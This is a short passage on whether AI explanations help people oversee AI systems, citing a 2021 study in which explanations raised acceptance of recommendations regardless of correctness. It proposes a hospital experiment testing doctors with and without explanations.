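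A similar problem arises when people use explanations of black boxes to oversee AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. That fits the meta-analysis Guo and colleagues cite, which showed no significant benefit.

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a diagnostic system's errors should test the doctors and the system together. It can show some doctors only the predictions and others the predictions with explanations, include cases where the system is wrong, and compare how many errors each group catches. If the explanations make doctors accept more wrong diagnoses, the hospital should not show them to doctors, even if the system's developers still use them for debugging.
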